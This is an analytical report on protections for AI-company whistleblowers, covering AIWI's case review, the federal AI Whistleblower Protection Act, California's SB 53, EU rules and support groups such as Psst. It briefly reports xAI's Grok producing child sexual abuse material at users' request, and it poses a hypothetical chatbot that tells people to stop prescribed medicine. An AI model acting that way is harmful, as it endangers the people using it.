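The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has published a wider set of cases with Blueprint for Free Speech, another whistleblowing organisation. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and selected 22, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It worked from public sources and invited the named whistleblowers to comment, though not all replied. It did not contact the companies.

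All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Their personal outcomes varied much more. Three founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found another job.

Only one of the six cases involves a group. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which AIWI files under the name of Daniel Kokotajlo. He had already taken his greatest risk alone when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which jeopardised about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* says the coalition emerged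 after he spoke publicly about this. Alexandra Abrams at Blue Origin and Holly Alpine at Microsoft were also far more exposed than most of the people they spoke for, so a group can protect its other members and still need one person to take a greater risk first.

AIWI credits the Right to Warn case with influencing California's AI whistleblower law, although it says elsewhere that the direct link is unknown. It also credits Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents on her own, with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. So one person with the right documents can have at least as much effect as a group. But Gibson told GIJN that technology companies learned from Haugen to lock down their information and watch their employees more closely. If so, the next person in Haugen's position will see fewer documents, which strengthens the case for several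 people combining what they know.

The 16 anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* notes that they outnumber the named cases it documented across nearly a decade. Some were effectively collective. In one, AIWI says, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Reporters brought many insiders' accounts together without an escrow in that case, as they did at Microsoft and The Knot. This works well when the sources all reach the same reporter, but the three at Meta did not.

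Neither set of cases can show that groups do better. AIWI studied disclosures that became public, so its finding that every named case led to some change leaves out people nobody listened to. Psst supports whistleblowers and promotes the cases it is proud of. There is also no comparison group. When many people witness wrongdoing, it is easier both to form a group and to prove what happened, so groups might succeed more often even if acting together made no difference.

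A fair test would follow people who raised similar concerns at similar companies, some alone and some together, and include those whose stories were never published. Psst could help by publishing what happened to the depositors it matched and to those it didn't. But it has made so few matches that even anonymous results might identify someone.

### How a group can add to the danger

Each worker who joins a group is another person the employer might identify. Suppose five workers each have a 5% chance of giving themselves away, independently of one another. The chance that the employer finds at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If finding one worker doesn't expose the others, each worker's own risk is still 5%. But if it leads the employer to the whole group, for example through names in her phone, all five face the 23% risk.

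The interviews at The Knot show how an employer that identifies one worker might find the next. Software can also narrow the search. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. A more detailed article gives such a tool more clues. If the article combines facts from two small teams, the company has two short lists of suspects. But a company that assumes there was only one leaker may look for someone who had access to all the facts and find nobody.

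Psst keeps matched depositors apart unless both agree to meet, so neither can accidentally expose the other. But depositors who never meet miss one of the benefits Gibson describes, which is that members of a collective can remain anonymous and still have "a handful of people" to talk to. Those who do talk leave a trail and depend on each other's discretion.

Mark MacGann, the Uber whistleblower on Psst's founding board, advises people to stay anonymous, because becoming a named whistleblower "completely transforms your life". Someone who still works at the company is probably better off not meeting the other depositors and relying on the lawyer for support. Former employees risk less by meeting them.

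## Laws, company channels and outside support for AI whistleblowers

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI worker may be worried about something legal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that private-sector workers depend on separate laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also require a legal violation, with New York the exception.

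The AI company employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did little for them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising those risks outside their companies. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

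OpenAI's exit agreements had shown why they were worried. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise, and the company backed down after the press took up the story. In July 2024 insiders also objected that OpenAI's NDAs appeared to make staff ask permission before going to a regulator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

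A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. But the law firm Debevoise notes in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC now puts less effort into enforcing it. The rule also doesn't help someone whose concern has nothing to do with investors.

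Suppose a safety tester at an AI company in California finds in testing that a new chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine. The company's public safety report leaves this result out. Her manager says the test was badly designed. She disagrees, but she can't name a law that the company has broken.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It would also cover reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national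 security. A reasonable belief would be enough, so a worker who turned out to be wrong could still be protected.

The worker could take her concern to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. If her employer punished her, she would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs.

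No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not require arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company.

The tester would be much better off under this bill, because bad medical advice can endanger public health even when it is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think the bill's most important feature is that it covers dangers that break no law. They argue that "danger" is not too loose a standard, since federal employees have used it for decades and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. Congress wrote its financial whistleblower laws after Enron collapsed and the 2008 crisis hit. They argue that it doesn't need to wait for a disaster with AI, because it already knows how companies keep insiders quiet.

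They still think the bill misses some of the pressures on AI workers. The month before, the three had published a more detailed analysis with Mark Gitau, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which the bill does not define and no other federal whistleblower law contains. The tester would have to show both that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company had handled the danger badly. Her employer could answer that her manager had looked into the result and found a flaw in the test, which is what she disputes. The objection is persuasive, and deleting the phrase would fix the problem.

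Some other gaps depend on who the worker is. Suppose the tester worked for an outside evaluation group that the AI company had invited to examine its model. She would be neither the company's employee nor its contractor, so the bill would not protect her against the company, even though she had seen the same missing result. A foreign worker might get her job back but have already lost her visa. Senior staff receive much of their pay in shares, and courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares.

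Another gap in the bill affects collective disclosure. The bill protects a person who helps with an official investigation, but Gitau and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly protect one who helps a colleague make a disclosure. If the tester reported her result to a regulator and another engineer had only helped her gather the evidence, that engineer might have no claim and would be safer making his own report.

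Even a covered worker has to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill would help in such cases by requiring a worker to show only that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would go further by having courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the employer can show otherwise. They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, since a few years of double pay is a small cost to a frontier AI company.

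The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 as the latest action. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the final defence bill omits the amendment and Congress doesn't pass the protections another way, the proposal will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

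### California's SB 53 and the fight over state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main AI-specific law that the tester could use today. The state's Labor Code (California, 2025) forbids frontier-model developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures, or adopting any policy or contract that prevents those disclosures. Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can investigate. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so the tester probably qualifies, but a salesperson or an office manager who saw the same document would not.

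SB 53 may not protect the tester because of what her concern is about. The law protects a report of danger only if the danger is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53's own transparency rules, but those rules also concern catastrophic risk. If the missing result had shown the model helping someone make a biological weapon, the tester would have a good argument on both grounds. Advice to stop taking medicine might not qualify, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

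Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists among the people a worker may safely tell. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when reporting through other channels has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Most of Psst's known cases have gone through the press, and without such a clause, neither measure would protect a worker who took that route.

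Federal politicians have also been trying to override state AI laws, so far without success. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts over the following year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. SB 53 therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026.

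In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said whistleblower standards "belong" at the federal level. The draft included its own whistleblower protections, which would have replaced those in the suspended state laws.

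The narrower bill that the two introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, may be worse for whistleblowers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target of the override but lists no whistleblower section to replace the one in SB 53. The override would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Protection from retaliation does not clearly fall under any of these, so SB 53's whistleblower clause might survive. But if the state's transparency rules were overridden, workers could no longer rely on the part of the clause that protects them when they report violations of those rules.

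LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan called for the override to work as a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version is more likely to be the starting point.

### The EU's rules

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. It requires most employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. It also protects some public disclosures, for instance when a worker has reported the matter to the authorities and they have failed to act.

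The EU's AI Act added protections for people who work with AI companies, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for their reports. These protections still require a suspected breach of the law, so they have the same gap as most American ones. But the AI Act regulates AI companies much more closely than any American statute does, so more of what worries an AI worker in Paris is likely to be a breach. The tester in California can't rely on this, even if her company sells the same chatbot in France.

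### What companies can do themselves

A company can act faster than any regulator. The tester's employer could rerun the test tomorrow, add the result to its report, or delay the release, all without revealing anything confidential. It may also know something she doesn't, such as that another team has already fixed the problem, or that her manager is right and the test was flawed. Debevoise advises companies to explain such context to people who raise concerns, and to answer them quickly, because a frustrated employee is more likely to go elsewhere.

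A good internal channel also benefits the company, at least when somebody may have committed a crime. Under a Justice Department programme that began in 2024, a company that reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint can usually avoid prosecution if it meets the programme's other conditions. The tester's case involves no obvious crime, so her employer doesn't have this reason to hurry.

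In October 2024, a few months after the dispute about its NDAs, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer finds the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Concerns go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if the employee later sued. Anyone in the tester's position would reasonably wonder whether the person reading her report was acting for her or for the company.

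Anthropic was preparing to publish its own whistleblowing policy in late 2025, which Transformer said would make it the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, was pleased that Anthropic was acting without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. He wanted to see whether it would also publish figures on how many people used its channel and what happened to their concerns, which OpenAI had not committed to doing.

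Koch's organisation had been campaigning for this since the summer of 2025. It asks every frontier AI company first to publish its policy, and then to report regularly on how well the system works. When the campaign began, only one of the six companies it addressed, OpenAI, had published a policy. The request is modest, since a policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Even so, Koch told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

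The second request is more useful. The tester can learn from a published policy where to send her report, but she would need figures to know whether a report had ever led to a change. Small numbers could identify people, but a company could avoid this by combining several years of figures.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Half of these people first reported inside their organisation. By their last report, over 80% had gone outside, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. These figures probably make internal channels look worse than they are, because employees whose companies listen to them rarely become famous whistleblowers. They still suggest that workers should prepare for an internal channel to fail before they use it.

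To make internal channels safer, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously and to send them monthly updates. But anonymity does little to protect the tester if only four people have seen the missing result, especially since her manager already knows that she objected.

### What outside support can add

Psst can talk to the tester even though she can't name a law that her employer has broken. According to its entry in AIWI's directory, Psst has experience with concerns about conduct that is legal but dangerous or unethical, and it puts almost everything in AI in this group because governments regulate so little of it. In explaining Psst's work to Semafor, Gibson said that without regulation the public has to rely on insiders to find out what AI companies are doing.

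Advice is most valuable before the tester has told anyone. Her company's legal team has no duty to advise her, but an outside lawyer could look for a legal violation she has missed. For example, if her company is publicly traded and used its safety report to attract investors, leaving out the result might break securities law, and she could report that to the SEC. The lawyer could also tell her whether SB 53 covers her, help her word an internal complaint so that it would count as a protected disclosure, and warn her against copying documents she has no right to take.

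Outside support can also help people whom a statute doesn't cover, such as the evaluator from another organisation or a worker abroad, but this help has practical limits. AIWI lists Psst's jurisdictions as the US and the UK, and its lawyers as licensed in California, New York and Washington, DC. A data worker in Nairobi could learn from Psst how to contact a journalist safely, but would need a local lawyer to explain what Kenyan law allows. Psst also turns away cases involving classified information and refers individual employment disputes to other lawyers.

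Psst can't stop the company from dismissing the tester. It can find her a lawyer, and it has a small defence fund. But a lawyer can only enforce rights that exist, and the fund would be little help to someone with as much at stake as Kokotajlo. Psst also can't make the company release the missing result. A regulator with the right powers could demand it, and a journalist could at least ask for it.

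So the tester would do best to see an outside lawyer first, then raise the matter inside the company in writing, unless the lawyer thought this would put her in danger. If the company ignored her, she could go to the Attorney General, but at present she would do so without clear protection. Neither a better company policy nor a better support group can provide that protection, which is the main reason to want the federal bill, even with its faults.

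### Where Psst and Scorah stand

Psst supports the bill. In June 2025, it and 21 other organisations signed a letter from the National Whistleblower Center (2025) to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. The signatories argued that AI insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that the public and policymakers had needed this evidence to act. Psst also signed an April 2025 letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, which concerned control of the company rather than whistleblowing itself. Mary Inman, one of Psst's founding board members, has criticised arbitration and exit agreements.

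The duties of Psst's 2026–27 legal fellow include projects on NDAs and amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case. Such briefs could matter a good deal if the federal bill passes as written, because judges would have to decide what counts as an "appropriate" response to danger. They could also help under existing law. Attaullah Baig's claim against Meta failed in March 2026 over what kind of report the law covers, and the next worker's claim may depend on how courts answer that question.

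These are the positions of Psst and its board members, and Scorah may not share all of them. She does not appear to have testified on any of these bills or published a detailed legal proposal. In an article on NDAs, she and Ariella Steinhorn appealed to company leaders to change their contracts voluntarily.

Scorah's most specific suggestion about where insiders should go, made with Rebecca Petras in April 2026, was for secure channels to state attorneys general, journalists and litigators. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General, but not one who gives the same information to a reporter.
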